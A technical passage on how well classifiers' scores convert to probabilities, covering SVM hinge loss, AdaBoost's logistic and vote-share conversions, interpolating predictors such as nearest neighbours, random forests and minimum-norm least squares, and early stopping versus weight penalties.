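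Steinwart showed that the share of examples that are support vectors approaches twice the Bayes error. For example, where η = 0.9, the ideal score is 1, and the 10% of examples with label 0 have a signed score of −1. These are all support vectors, and they pull the score down. An equal number of examples with label 1 must pull it up to keep it near 1, so 20% of the examples are support vectors.

Bartlett and Tewari asked whether another loss could identify η and still leave most training points unused. The table compares the hinge loss with four alternatives. The squared hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m)², and the mixed loss is one third of the squared hinge loss plus two thirds of the hinge loss.

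| Loss | Ideal score at η = 0.6 | Ideal score at η = 0.9 | Ideal score at η = 0.99 | Support vectors where η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Mixed | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Squared hinge | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 100% |
| Log loss | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 100% |
| Exponential, e^(−m) | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.30 | 100% |

With the mixed loss, the ideal score is 4η − 2 for η between 1/4 and 3/4, so one can recover any probability in that range from the score. The score is −1 for all η below 1/4 and 1 for all η above 3/4. Every training point with η between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes a support vector. Outside that range, the share of points that are support vectors falls linearly, reaching zero at η = 0 and η = 1.

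The paper proves that this trade-off holds generally for convex losses that give the right sign. If such a loss identifies a single probability q above one half, then all training points with η between 1 − q and q become support vectors. The bank needs to know whether η is above or below about 0.95, and a loss that identifies η = 0.95 would keep every training point with η between 0.05 and 0.95. The bank could reduce the number of support vectors only by giving up the extreme probabilities, not by giving up those near one half, which it doesn't need.

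### AdaBoost and its formula for probabilities

Boosting combines many simple classifiers, usually small decision trees, into one score. AdaBoost, the best-known version, starts with equal weights on all training examples and repeats four steps:

1. Fit a tree g to the weighted examples. It outputs +1 or −1 for each input.
2. Compute its weighted error rate ε and set its vote to α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
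3. Add α × g to the total score F.
4. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and of every other example by e^(−α), then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

If a tree has a weighted error rate of 0.2, its vote is 0.69. The weights of its mistakes double and the other weights halve, so after rescaling the mistakes carry half the total weight. The next tree has to do better on them.

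Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani showed in *Additive logistic regression* (2000) that these steps amount to minimizing the exponential loss e^(−m) one tree at a time. At an input with probability η, the expected loss is ηe^(−F) + (1 − η)e^F. Its slope is zero when ηe^(−F) = (1 − η)e^F, which gives F = ½ ln(η/(1 − η)). Solving for η yields a formula for converting the score into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−2F)).

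2F is therefore a logit, but the derivation assumes that F minimizes the expected loss over the population. AdaBoost minimizes the loss on the training set. If sums of trees can separate that set, the training loss has no minimum and F keeps growing.

### Probabilities that drift towards 0 and 1

In *Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation*, Mease, Wyner and Buja (2007) tested the formula on simulated data, for which they knew η(x). They ran AdaBoost for up to 800 rounds, mostly with eight-node trees. They also ran LogitBoost, a variant that minimizes log loss and that many researchers expected to give better probabilities.

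In their simplest simulation, the inputs are points in a 50-by-50 square. The probability of label 1 is 1 near the centre and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 28 from it. With 1,000 training examples, both AdaBoost and LogitBoost gave fairly accurate probabilities after five rounds. After 800 rounds, LogitBoost gave almost every new input a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, and AdaBoost's probabilities had also started to cluster near 0 and 1. The decision boundary, where η is one half, stayed accurate throughout.

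One simulation, with ten features and 500 training examples, tracked the boosting scores of new inputs whose true probability was between 0.7 and 0.8. If the scores were half the log-odds, they would be between 0.42 and 0.69. Their median instead grew roughly linearly with the number of rounds and passed 6 by round 800, which corresponds to a probability above 0.99999. Stopping the boosting at different rounds could therefore give almost any probability above one half for these inputs.

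The growth is linear, as it is under normalized gradient descent, because AdaBoost rescales the example weights after every round, so a tree's vote depends on its weighted error rate and not on how small the loss has become.

The results after 800 rounds varied with the amount of noise and data:

| Features | Training examples | Bayes error | AdaBoost error rate | AdaBoost probability error | LogitBoost probability error |
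|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

With 5,000 examples and ten features, AdaBoost's probabilities stayed fairly accurate, although separation would eventually make them inaccurate too. In the simulation with 1,000 features, η(x) is always 0.03 or 0.97. Predicting 0.5 for every input would give a probability error of 0.22, which is lower than either boosting method's. Their probabilities got worse from the first round while their error rates kept falling. Replacing the trees with stumps (trees with a single split) only slowed the deterioration.

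Real data showed the same pattern. On the Sonar data set, which has 208 examples and 60 features, nearly every predicted probability was close to 0 or 1, so each method's squared error matched its error rate (0.11 for AdaBoost and 0.16 for LogitBoost).

### Vote shares that are too timid

In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, a conference paper first presented in 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012) found the opposite distortion. They scored each AdaBoost prediction by dividing the total vote of the trees that chose label 1 by the total vote of all trees. This score looks like a probability because it is between 0 and 1.

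They tested boosted trees on eight binary problems: forest cover, census records, two versions of letter recognition, a remote-sensing image, particle physics and two medical data sets. After 1,024 rounds, all eight reliability diagrams had a steep sigmoid shape, which indicates underconfidence at both ends. On seven of the problems, no predictions came near 0 or 1. The exception was recognizing the letter O, where only 3% of examples were positive. On the forest data, which they followed from the first round, more boosting moved the predictions away from 0 and 1 towards the decision boundary.

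The paper attributes this to AdaBoost's tendency towards a large margin. The margin is the signed score divided by the total vote, so it is 1 when all the trees classify an example correctly. AdaBoost gives the most weight to the hardest examples, so new trees increase the margins of examples near the boundary and reduce the margins of easy ones. As a result, few inputs get a nearly unanimous vote, even when their labels are nearly certain.

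Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also tried the logistic formula on the same eight problems. The table shows how the average log loss changed compared with using vote shares. For each method, they reported the best result from several kinds of tree and numbers of rounds.

| Method | Boosted stumps | Boosted full trees |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−2F)) | −23% | +16% |
| Boosting on log loss | −19% | +3% |
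| Sigmoid fitted to held-out data (Platt scaling) | −24% | −21% |

For boosted stumps, the logistic formula worked about as well as fitting a sigmoid. Boosted full trees can separate most training sets, and when they did, the formula pushed their probabilities to 0 or 1. On the balanced version of letter recognition, the formula raised the log loss of boosted trees by 35%, while a fitted sigmoid lowered it by 63%. Boosting on log loss failed with full trees for the same reason, even though the researchers could choose the best number of rounds.

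### One score, two conversions

The two papers therefore agree. AdaBoost's vote shares are underconfident and its logistic probabilities are overconfident, and both come from the same trees. If A is the total vote of all trees, the vote share is v = ½(1 + F/A), so

logistic probability = σ(2F) = σ(2A × (2v − 1)).

Suppose 800 trees have a vote of 0.1 each, and 430 of them predict label 1 for an input with η = 0.75. The vote share is about 0.54, which is too low. The total vote A is 80 and the score F is 6, so the logit 2F is 12 and the logistic probability is 0.999994. Another 800 trees that split the same way would leave the vote share unchanged but double the logit to 24.

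Both conversions turn the vote margin 2v − 1, here 0.075, into a logit by multiplying it. Reading the vote share as a probability multiplies a margin near zero by about 2, and the logistic formula multiplies it by 2A, or 160. The correct probability for this input is 0.75, which has a logit of 1.1, so the right multiplier is about 15. Neither conversion uses information about how often the label is 1 at a given vote share. The fitted sigmoid did well for both stumps and trees because held-out data supply that information.

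SVM scores pose the same problem. As a baseline, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana rescaled them so that the lowest score became 0 and the highest became 1, though they warned that this is not a good method. If the scores range from −10 to 10, an input with a score of 1 gets a probability of 0.55, however reliable its label is. If every score is at the SVM's ideal value of −1 or 1, rescaling gives only 0s and 1s, so the ECE equals the error rate.

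Their comparison covered ten learning methods and used 1,000 held-out examples for recalibration. Before recalibration, the best probabilities came from neural networks and from random forests and bagged trees, which average trees trained separately on resampled data. Recalibration helped boosted trees, boosted stumps, SVMs and naive Bayes most, and made neural networks slightly worse. Afterwards, boosted trees had the lowest squared error and SVMs were in the next group. So at realistic sample sizes, SVM scores contain useful information about η(x), even though the ideal score does not.

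### Probabilities from decisions alone

Elkan had explained that changing the mix of labels in the training set moves the decision boundary to a different probability, and Mease and colleagues used this to avoid converting scores. If the bank counts every fraud in its training set 20 times, the odds of a legitimate payment fall by a factor of 20 at every input. An ordinary classifier trained on this set should predict label 1 only where η is above 20/21, which is the bank's threshold.

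Exact copies of the frauds work only for a while, because AdaBoost treats 20 copies as one example with a larger starting weight, and the effect of starting weights fades over the rounds. In the simulation on the square, the boundary for η = 0.9 was about right after 50 rounds, but by round 1,000 it had drifted towards the boundary for η = 0.5. Adding a little random noise to the copies kept the boundary in place even after 5,000 rounds.

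Training nine classifiers, one for each threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, gives a probability to within about 0.05 if all their decisions are right. When the training sets were made by removing examples of one label instead of adding copies, this method reduced AdaBoost's probability error from 0.19 to 0.07 in the noisier simulation with 500 examples, and from 0.27 to 0.18 with 1,000 features. In the easiest simulation, it was slightly worse than the logistic formula, with an error of 0.06 against 0.05. So AdaBoost's decisions remain informative at several thresholds even when the probabilities computed from its score are useless.

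### Gradient boosting today

The widely used libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost implement gradient boosting. For classification, they usually add trees to reduce the log loss, so the total score is itself a logit. The LogitBoost results suggest that large trees and long training would make that logit overconfident. In practice, developers limit the size of the trees, shrink each tree's contribution and often stop training early.

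Boosting has a theoretical calibration guarantee only in a restricted form. Futami and Nitanda prove that gradient-boosted trees can reach a smooth calibration error of ε after on the order of 1/ε rounds, without assuming that the data are separable. Their version averages the trees instead of summing them, so the logit can never exceed the largest output of a single tree. The proof also requires trees at least as deep as the number of features. The bound includes the ratio of possible leaves to examples, and with 20 features each tree could have about a million leaves. Futami and Nitanda acknowledge that shallow trees are often well calibrated in practice, which their theorem does not explain.

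Recent measurements differ on how well calibrated boosting libraries are. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on binary tasks from the TabArena collection of tabular data. CatBoost had the second-best average rank for log loss, and recalibration generally made its log loss worse. This may be partly because recalibration needs held-out examples, which leaves fewer for training.

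In *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, Manokhin (2026) used the same results for 30 tasks to test calibration with Spiegelhalter's Z. This statistic measures how many standard deviations a classifier's squared error is from the value expected if its probabilities were correct. Values beyond ±1.96 count as significant miscalibration, and they occurred in 40% of the test sets for CatBoost, 81% for LightGBM and 97% for XGBoost. Recalibration lowered XGBoost's log loss by more than 10% on average.

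These percentages don't measure how large the errors are, because Z grows with the size of the test set. A classifier that predicts 0.9 where the true share is 0.88 has an expected Z of about 0.7 on 100 examples but 6.7 on 10,000. Manokhin reports only the absolute value of Z, so the results don't show whether XGBoost was overconfident or underconfident.

Other studies found little miscalibration to correct in boosted models. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), XGBoost had an ECE of about 0.022 before recalibration, and the recalibration methods tested barely helped or made it slightly worse. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports calibration slopes between 0.91 and 1.08 before recalibration, so the logits were sometimes slightly too large in magnitude and sometimes slightly too small.

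*CalArena* covers eight models, including all three libraries, on 104 binary data sets, with settings chosen for each data set on validation data. No recalibration method consistently improved on the original probabilities, but the main results do not separate boosting from the other models. Manokhin and Grønhaug describe their baselines as out-of-the-box models. The difference in tuning may explain why XGBoost did so much worse in their comparison, but neither study tested this.

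## Which interpolating predictors can still recover probabilities

An interpolating predictor has to give wrong probabilities at its training inputs. If η(x) = 0.9 and the training payment at x was a fraud, an exact fit gives that payment a probability of 0 of being legitimate. But new payments almost never coincide with training payments, so the quality of the probabilities depends on the predictor's outputs between training inputs. Those outputs differ greatly among predictors that fit the same noisy labels exactly.

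### Copying the nearest label

The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training input. Suppose every input has label 1 with probability η = 0.9. The copied label and the new input's own label are independent, so they differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Because the rule outputs only 0s and 1s, its ECE equals its error rate, 0.18. Its probability error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

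More data doesn't help, because each prediction still depends on a single label. When η varies, the nearest training input gets closer to the new input as the sample grows, and its η approaches that of the new input. The error rate then tends to the average of 2η(1 − η). *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) starts from this classical limit, which is at most twice the Bayes error.

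The nearest-neighbour rule does output label 1 for the correct share of inputs, 90%. It behaves as if it drew each label at random with the true probability. The best decision rule would instead output 1 every time.

### Neural networks that reproduce label noise

Some neural networks do much the same. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, and relabelled 30% of the cats in the training set as objects. They then trained a network until it fitted every training label. On new photographs, it called roughly 30% of cats objects, whereas the most accurate rule for data labelled this way would call every cat an animal. The network rarely called other animals objects, although the training labels didn't identify which animals were cats.

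A related experiment on the ten original classes varied the share of one class that carried a wrong label. The best rule would never output the wrong label while that share was below half, and would always output it once the share passed half. Instead, the network's share of wrong outputs rose at almost the same rate as the share of wrong labels. Decision trees trained to fit every label did the same on a DNA classification task.

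Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that an interpolating classifier's outputs have nearly the same mix of labels as the data within each group of inputs, provided the same kind of model could learn the grouping (such as cats versus everything else) from the same number of examples. They prove this for the nearest-neighbour rule. The pattern failed for a simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs, and for a network whose training stopped before it had fitted the noise.

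A network can match the mix of labels within a group and still give probabilities that are far from correct for individual inputs. If its choice of which cats to call objects is unrelated to the noise in the test labels, the network disagrees with those labels on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cats, compared with 30% for the best rule. Treating its decisions as probabilities of 0 and 1 would give an ECE of 0.42 on cats. The experiments covered only decisions, so they do not show whether the network's own probabilities were any better.

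### Averaging neighbours and still fitting every label

The usual way to get probabilities from neighbours is to average the labels of the k nearest ones. With 100 neighbours and η = 0.9, the probability error falls from 0.09 to 0.0009. But an equal-weight average no longer fits the training labels, since a fraud's own label is only one of the 100 being averaged.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra restore the exact fit by changing the weights. Let tᵢ be the distance to the i-th neighbour divided by the distance to neighbour k + 1, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The prediction is

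f(x) = (w₁y₁ + … + w_k y_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k), with wᵢ = 1/tᵢ^δ.

As x approaches a training input, that input's weight goes to infinity, so the prediction approaches its label. At any x that is not a training input, all the weights are finite and the other neighbours also affect the prediction.

A wrong label has a large effect only on predictions very close to it. With ten features, δ = 2 and k = 100, a mislabelled neighbour halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood (t = 0.5) has a weight of 4. The average weight is 1.25, so the other 99 neighbours have a total weight of about 124, and the wrong label lowers the prediction only from 0.90 to 0.87. Lowering it below one half would take a weight of about 100, which means t = 0.1. Neighbours are spread roughly evenly over the volume of a ten-dimensional ball, so the chance that a particular one is this close is about 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

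The weights must not grow too fast near zero. In d dimensions, the chance that t is below s is s^d. The average weight is therefore d/(d − δ), and the average squared weight is d/(d − 2δ), which is finite only if δ is less than d/2. For large k, the noise in the prediction is then

variance of f ≈ η(1 − η)/k × (d − δ)² / (d(d − 2δ)).

The last factor is the amount by which interpolation multiplies the variance. In the example it is 1.07, so fitting every label exactly gives about 7% more variance than weighting the neighbours equally. In high dimensions the condition on δ is easy to meet, because hardly any volume lies close to a point.

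When η varies, a larger k averages out more noise but brings in neighbours with a different η. If η has a limited slope and the inputs are evenly spread, the best choice of k makes the probability error shrink like n^(−2/(2+d)). Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, first proved that an interpolating rule can reach this rate, for a version with a neighbourhood of fixed radius. No method, interpolating or not, can beat this rate without further assumptions. The rate is still slow, because with ten features, halving the probability error takes 64 times as much data.

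Belkin, Hsu and Mitra prove that if labels are noisy everywhere, then as the training set grows, inputs on which the predictor makes the wrong decision come arbitrarily close to every point, even though their total probability tends to zero. The predictor's largest error therefore doesn't vanish, although its average error does. The three researchers suggest this as a mechanism for adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered imperceptibly to make a classifier fail.

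### Straight lines between labels

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra also analyse a rule that averages only a few labels. It divides the input space into simplices (segments in one dimension, triangles in two, tetrahedra in three) with a training input at each corner, and interpolates linearly inside each simplex. A prediction is thus a weighted average of d + 1 labels. For a random point in a simplex, the squared weights add up to 2/(d + 2) on average, so with a large training set the probability error is about

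2/(d + 2) × η(1 − η).

It falls as the number of features grows, but it never reaches zero for a fixed number of features, because the rule never averages more than d + 1 labels. If one corner has the wrong label, that label determines the outcome only in the region where its weight is above one half. This region is 1/2^d of the simplex, or about a thousandth when d is 10.

The table compares the three rules for η = 0.9, ten features and a large training set. All three fit every training label.

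| Rule | Probability error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Linear interpolation in simplices | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| 100 neighbours with weights 1/t² | 0.001 | 0.025 |

### Random forests

A random forest averages hundreds of decision trees, each trained on its own bootstrap resample and limited to a random subset of the features at each split. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra point out that in one dimension, the average of infinitely many trees with randomly placed cuts is a straight line between neighbouring labels, so such a forest coincides with interpolation in simplices.

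In *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) mapped the probabilities predicted by random forests they trained on three medical data sets. The predicted probability peaked around each training case that had the outcome. These peaks merged into a plateau where such cases clustered and were narrow spikes around isolated cases. The spikes have little effect on predictions for new patients, who are unlikely to fall within them.

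Ordinary forests classify their training data correctly, but their probabilities don't quite match the labels. Suppose the trees are fully grown and η = 0.9. For a fraud in the training set, about 63% of the trees have it in their resample and output 0, while the others average about 0.9, so the forest's probability is about 0.33. For a legitimate payment in the training set, it is about 0.96. These probabilities are all on the correct side of one half, but the forest looks underconfident on the training data because more extreme probabilities would fit the labels better.

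Barreñada and colleagues measured the effect on new data by simulating 192 scenarios with known true probabilities. They varied the number and type of features, signal strength, training set size (200 or 4,000) and minimum leaf size (2 or 20 cases). On the training data, the median calibration slope ranged from 1.10 to 19.4, and a slope above 1 means underconfidence. On new data it ranged from 0.45 to 2.34, so forests were overconfident in some scenarios and underconfident in others, and the training slope did not predict the test slope.

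In 114 scenarios, the forest gave nearly every training case with the outcome a higher probability than nearly every training case without it. The median probability error in these scenarios was 0.010 and the median slope on new data was 0.92, compared with 0.006 and 1.10 in the other 78. The two groups also differ in their features and leaf sizes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fitting the labels. However, an error of 0.010 is far below the nearest-neighbour rule's 0.09.

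Results varied more across the medical data sets. For ovarian tumours, calibration was much better on new patients than on the training data. For brain injury, calibration on new patients was decent for the common outcomes. For types of stroke, it was poor on both new patients and the training data. Barreñada and colleagues advise against fully grown trees when the aim is to estimate a probability. When they chose the minimum leaf size by log loss, it was 8, 261 and 591 cases for the three data sets, far above the usual software defaults.

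Averaging does not guarantee good probabilities either. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) gives a simulated example in which a forest reaches the Bayes error but its probabilities are very poor. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) cites two studies in which correcting each tree before averaging made the final probabilities worse, sometimes worse than those of an uncorrected forest. A likely reason is that averaging already pulls probabilities away from 0 and 1, so correcting the trees as well pulls them too far.

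### Least squares with more features than examples

Linear classifiers can absorb a wrong label in a similar way, although they have no neighbourhoods. If the labels are +1 and −1 and training minimises the squared error between score and label, the best score at an input with probability η is 2η − 1, so (1 + score)/2 can serve as the predicted probability. With more features than examples, many weight vectors give every example a score exactly equal to its label. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator. Its length stays finite, whereas under log loss the weights grow without limit.

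These weights are a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. If the number of features, d, is very large and the features have equal variance, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. Each input's term in the sum then determines almost all of that input's own score, but adds only a small random amount, about 1/√d, to the score of a new input. With n = 1,000 examples and d = 100,000 features, these random amounts typically add up to about √(n/d) = 0.1. A wrong label therefore has its full effect on the score of its own input and very little effect on other scores.

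The influence of correct labels is diluted too. Suppose the true label is the sign of one of the 100,000 features. The part of a new input's score that comes from this feature is typically about 0.8 × n/d = 0.008 in size, far smaller than the random part, so the classifier gets 47% of new labels wrong.

Overfitting is called benign when a predictor fits noisy labels exactly and its excess risk still tends to zero. This can happen when a few high-variance features carry the signal and a great many low-variance features absorb the noise. The weight vector with the smallest norm favours high-variance features because even a small weight on them has a large effect on the predictions.

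### When the signs are right and the scores too small

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, found that good decisions require much less than good scores. They assume normal features and a true score that depends on one high-variance feature. If z is the true score in standard deviations, the learned score of a new input is

score = S × z + C × noise,

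where the noise is standard normal. They call S the survival of the signal and C the contamination. For a true score scaled to have variance 1,

- the mean squared error of the score is (1 − S)² + C², and
- the learned score has the wrong sign with probability ½ − arctan(S/C)/π.

Accurate scores require S near 1 and C near 0, but accurate decisions only require C to be much smaller than S. If S = 0.01 and C = 0.001, the sign is wrong 3% of the time, but the squared error is 0.98, barely below the error of 1 from scoring every input as zero.

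Muthukumar and colleagues prove that this happens across a range of settings. As the sample grows, the outcome depends on how strongly the variances favour the features that matter. If they favour them strongly, both the scores and the decisions become accurate. If they favour them moderately, the decisions become perfect while S shrinks to zero. If the variances differ too little, the decisions are no better than coin flips. One of their simulations had 529 examples, 12,167 features and 23 high-variance features. If we plug these sizes into the theorem, the moderate case covers favoured features with roughly 5 to 24 times the variance of the others.

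If we now flip 10% of the labels at random, η becomes 0.9 on one side of the true boundary and 0.1 on the other. With S = 0.01 and C = 0.001, the classifier predicts 0 or 1 at every training example, but its typical predictions elsewhere are 0.505 and 0.495. Its probability error is about 0.16, the same as if it always predicted 0.5.

The ECE is about 0.37 here, because the label is 1 for most of the inputs with predictions slightly above 0.5. But the distance from calibration is at most 0.004, because moving the predictions by that much on average would make them a constant 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated when both labels are equally common. The distance is this small even though the probabilities are nearly useless as they stand.

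Most of the probability error can be corrected, because whether a prediction is above or below 0.5 is informative about the label. Replacing the predictions in each of these two groups with the group's share of label 1 in held-out data would cut the error from 0.16 to about 0.02.

The same direction can produce the opposite error. If every example is a support vector with a signed score of exactly 1, the maximum-margin vector ŵ is also the minimum-norm interpolator. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that, for features of equal variance and labels unrelated to them, this very probably happens with more than 10n ln n + n − 1 features, or about 70,000 for 1,000 examples. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu widened the conditions considerably in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020). Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu showed in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with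 very high-dimensional features* (2021) that, for independent features, the two vectors coincide only if the number of features grows faster than the number of examples.

When the two solutions coincide, gradient descent on log loss converges to the direction of the least-squares fit. In the example with flipped labels, both classifiers would make the same decisions, with an error rate of about 0.125. Least squares would give probabilities close to 0.5, while log loss would eventually give probabilities close to 0 and 1, with an ECE of 0.125.

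### A limit for linear classifiers

If the length of the weights is so easy to change, can the right length always rescue a linear classifier that fits noisy labels? Theorem 4.2 of Wu and colleagues implies that in some populations it cannot, at least not quickly. The theorem covers every linear classifier that gets all the training labels right, however a developer found it. It assumes that

- the inputs are normally distributed and the labels follow a logistic model,
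- the standard deviation of the true logit lies between two positive constants, so the labels stay noisy,
- only k independent directions carry signal, and n is at least a constant times k ln k, and
- the inputs vary in a number of independent directions (the rank of their covariance) of order n ln n.

Then, with high probability, the excess error rate of every such classifier is at least a constant times 1/√(ln n).

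Combining this with Proposition 2.1 of the same paper, by which the excess error rate is at most twice the square root of the probability error, gives a limit on the probabilities:

probability error ≥ constant × 1/ln n.

The same limit applies after any positive rescaling of the weights, since the decisions stay the same. No choice of length for the weight vector therefore makes the probability error fall faster than about 1/ln n. This is an inference from the two results of Wu and colleagues, who do not state it themselves. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

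A rough geometric argument gives the same rate. The learned weights have a part along the true direction and a part perpendicular to it. In a noisy population, a fixed share of the training labels clearly contradicts the true score, and only the perpendicular part can put those examples on the side of their labels. If the inputs vary equally in D directions, a perpendicular part of length v produces squared scores that add up to at most about Dv² over the training set. To overturn the true score on a fixed share of n examples, v² must be at least of order n/D relative to the squared length of the true part, which is 1/ln n when D is of order n ln n. The weights are therefore tilted away from the true direction, and for small angles the grouping loss grows with the square of the tilt.

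However, the sketch gives reason to doubt the theorem's rate for decisions. A small tilt changes decisions only near the true boundary, where η is close to one half and a wrong decision adds little excess error. This suggests that the smallest possible excess error rate is of order 1/ln n, not 1/√(ln n). Buna and colleagues prove the same 1/ln n lower bound for Gaussian mixtures. With that weaker rate, Proposition 2.1 would give only 1/(ln n)² for the probability error, and the limit of 1/ln n would depend on the geometric argument instead.

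The limit does not rule out calibration. The length-and-angle formula shows that, for normally distributed inputs, a suitable length can bring the ECE close to zero even though inputs with different true probabilities still share a prediction. The limit also does not apply to nonlinear rules such as the weighted neighbours.

Wu and colleagues note that their results don't contradict benign overfitting. Extra directions give the classifier more room to fit wrong labels without tilting its weights away from the true ones, provided the signal is strong enough not to be lost among them. If the number of directions, D, is n^1.5 instead of n ln n, the squared tilt caused by the noise can be as small as 1/√n. For a million examples, that is 0.001 instead of 0.07, ignoring constants.

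## Early stopping and weight penalties

A developer can stop gradient descent while the training loss is still well above zero, before the classifier fits every label, including the wrong ones. Alternatively, the developer can add to the loss a penalty on the length of the weight vector and train to convergence. If the labels follow a logistic model and the stopping time or penalty is well chosen, the predicted probabilities under either method converge to the true probabilities η(x) as the data grow, even when there are more features than examples.

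### How stopping early keeps the weights short

In the one-weight example, training passes through the correct weight at t = 10.2. With many weights, gradient descent may never come near the true ones, but Wu and colleagues use a comparison lemma to prove that it passes through weights that have a small norm and fit the training data well.

Let w be the weights after training from zero for time t (the step size times the number of steps), and let u be any other weights. Write ‖u‖ for the length of u, and loss(u) for its average log loss on the training set. If the step size is small enough, then

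loss(w) + ‖w − u‖²/(2t) ≤ loss(u) + ‖u‖²/(2t).

The proof has four steps:

1. A small enough step always lowers the training loss, by at least half the step size times the squared length of the slope.
2. The log loss is convex, so it lies above its tangents. Together with the first step, this means that a step of size s to new weights w′ changes the squared distance from u by at most 2s × (loss(u) − loss(w′)). As long as the loss is above loss(u), every step brings the weights closer to u.
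3. Adding this up over all steps cancels the intermediate distances. Only the first, ‖u‖², and the last, ‖w − u‖², remain.
4. The loss falls at every step, so the final loss is at most the average loss along the way. Substituting it and dividing by 2t gives the lemma.

Suppose training stops as soon as the training loss falls to loss(u) or below. One step earlier, the loss was at least loss(u), so by the lemma ‖w − u‖ was at most ‖u‖, and w was at most twice as long as u. The last step adds at most 1 to the length. If u is the vector of true weights, the stopped classifier fits the training data at least as well as u does, and its weight vector is at most about twice as long.

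In the one-weight example, this rule stops at exactly the right weight.

### Why the probabilities become accurate

Short weights matter because their training loss is a reliable guide to their loss on new data. Suppose the inputs are normal and vary in many independent directions, possibly infinitely many, with variances v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … that add up to V. The labels follow a logistic model with true weights w\*, and the true logit has finite variance. Let u be a simplified version of w\* that keeps only the k directions contributing most to the true logit. If training stops when its loss reaches loss(u), the excess log loss of the stopped weights w is the sum of

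- the population loss of w minus its training loss,
- the training loss of w minus that of u,
- the training loss of u minus its population loss, and
- the excess log loss of u.

The stopping rule makes the second term zero or negative. The first and third are small because, up to logarithmic factors, training loss and population loss differ by at most about W√(V/n) for all weights of length W or less, provided V is at least about 1. The fourth is at most half the variance of the part of the true logit that u leaves out. Wu and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 combines these bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ,

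excess log loss ≤ C × [ √(max(1, V‖u‖²) × ln²(n/δ) / n) + variance left out ],

where C is a constant. If k grows slowly enough with n, both terms tend to zero. The probability error is at most half the excess log loss, so it tends to zero as well, and so does the ECE. For weights that grow without limit, as they do when training continues on separable data, W has no upper limit and the argument fails at the first term.

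Theorem 3.2 gives a faster rate when w\* itself has finite length. Training now stops when its loss reaches loss(w\*), and for any k,

excess log loss ≤ C‖w\*‖ × [ k/n + √((v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)/n) + √V × ln(n‖w\*‖V/δ)/n ].

The number k no longer affects the stopping time, so one can choose the k that gives the lowest bound. For example, if the variance in direction i is 1/i², the total variance beyond direction k is about 1/k, and the first two terms of the bound are k/n and 1/√(kn). These are equal at k = n^(1/3), which is 10 directions for 1,000 examples, and the bound then falls like n^(−2/3). The table shows the rates for two choices of true weights, ignoring logarithmic factors.

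| Squared true weight in direction i | Theorem | Excess log loss and probability error | ECE | Data needed to halve the log loss bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i² | 3.1 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) | 4 times |
| 1/i² | 3.2 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/3) | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 3.1 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/6) | 8 times |

In the last row the true weights are infinitely long, so Theorem 3.2 does not apply. These are upper bounds, and Wu and colleagues say that neither theorem captures the exact trade-off between stopping too early and too late. In populations where every separator's excess error rate falls no faster than about 1/√(ln n), a separator needs exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error. The upper bounds are enough to show that early stopping needs only polynomially many in these populations, under weak conditions.

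Wu and colleagues' simulation uses the same variances, with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples. The true weights are 1 in the 100 directions with the highest variance and 0 in the others. The true logit has a standard deviation of about 1.28, and even the best classifier gets about 29% of labels wrong. The excess log loss and excess error rate were both small with a suitable stopping time, but grew once training approached a perfect fit. If training never stopped, the ECE would eventually reach at least 0.29.

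Both stopping rules require knowing the training loss of the true weights, or of a simplified version of them, which is possible only in a simulation. Wu and colleagues therefore describe their result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a practical algorithm.

### Early stopping compared with a penalty

Training with a weight penalty minimizes loss(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖², where u is the weight vector and λ is the strength of the penalty. This sum has a minimum even on separable data, because once u is long enough, the penalty grows faster than the loss falls. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses such a penalty for probes, which are linear classifiers that detect a concept in a language model's internal activity. The training data for probes are often nearly separable.

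Stopping at time t has roughly the same effect as a penalty of λ = 1/t. Wu and colleagues prove that the penalized weights u and the stopped weights w then satisfy

‖w − u‖ ≤ ‖w‖/√2.

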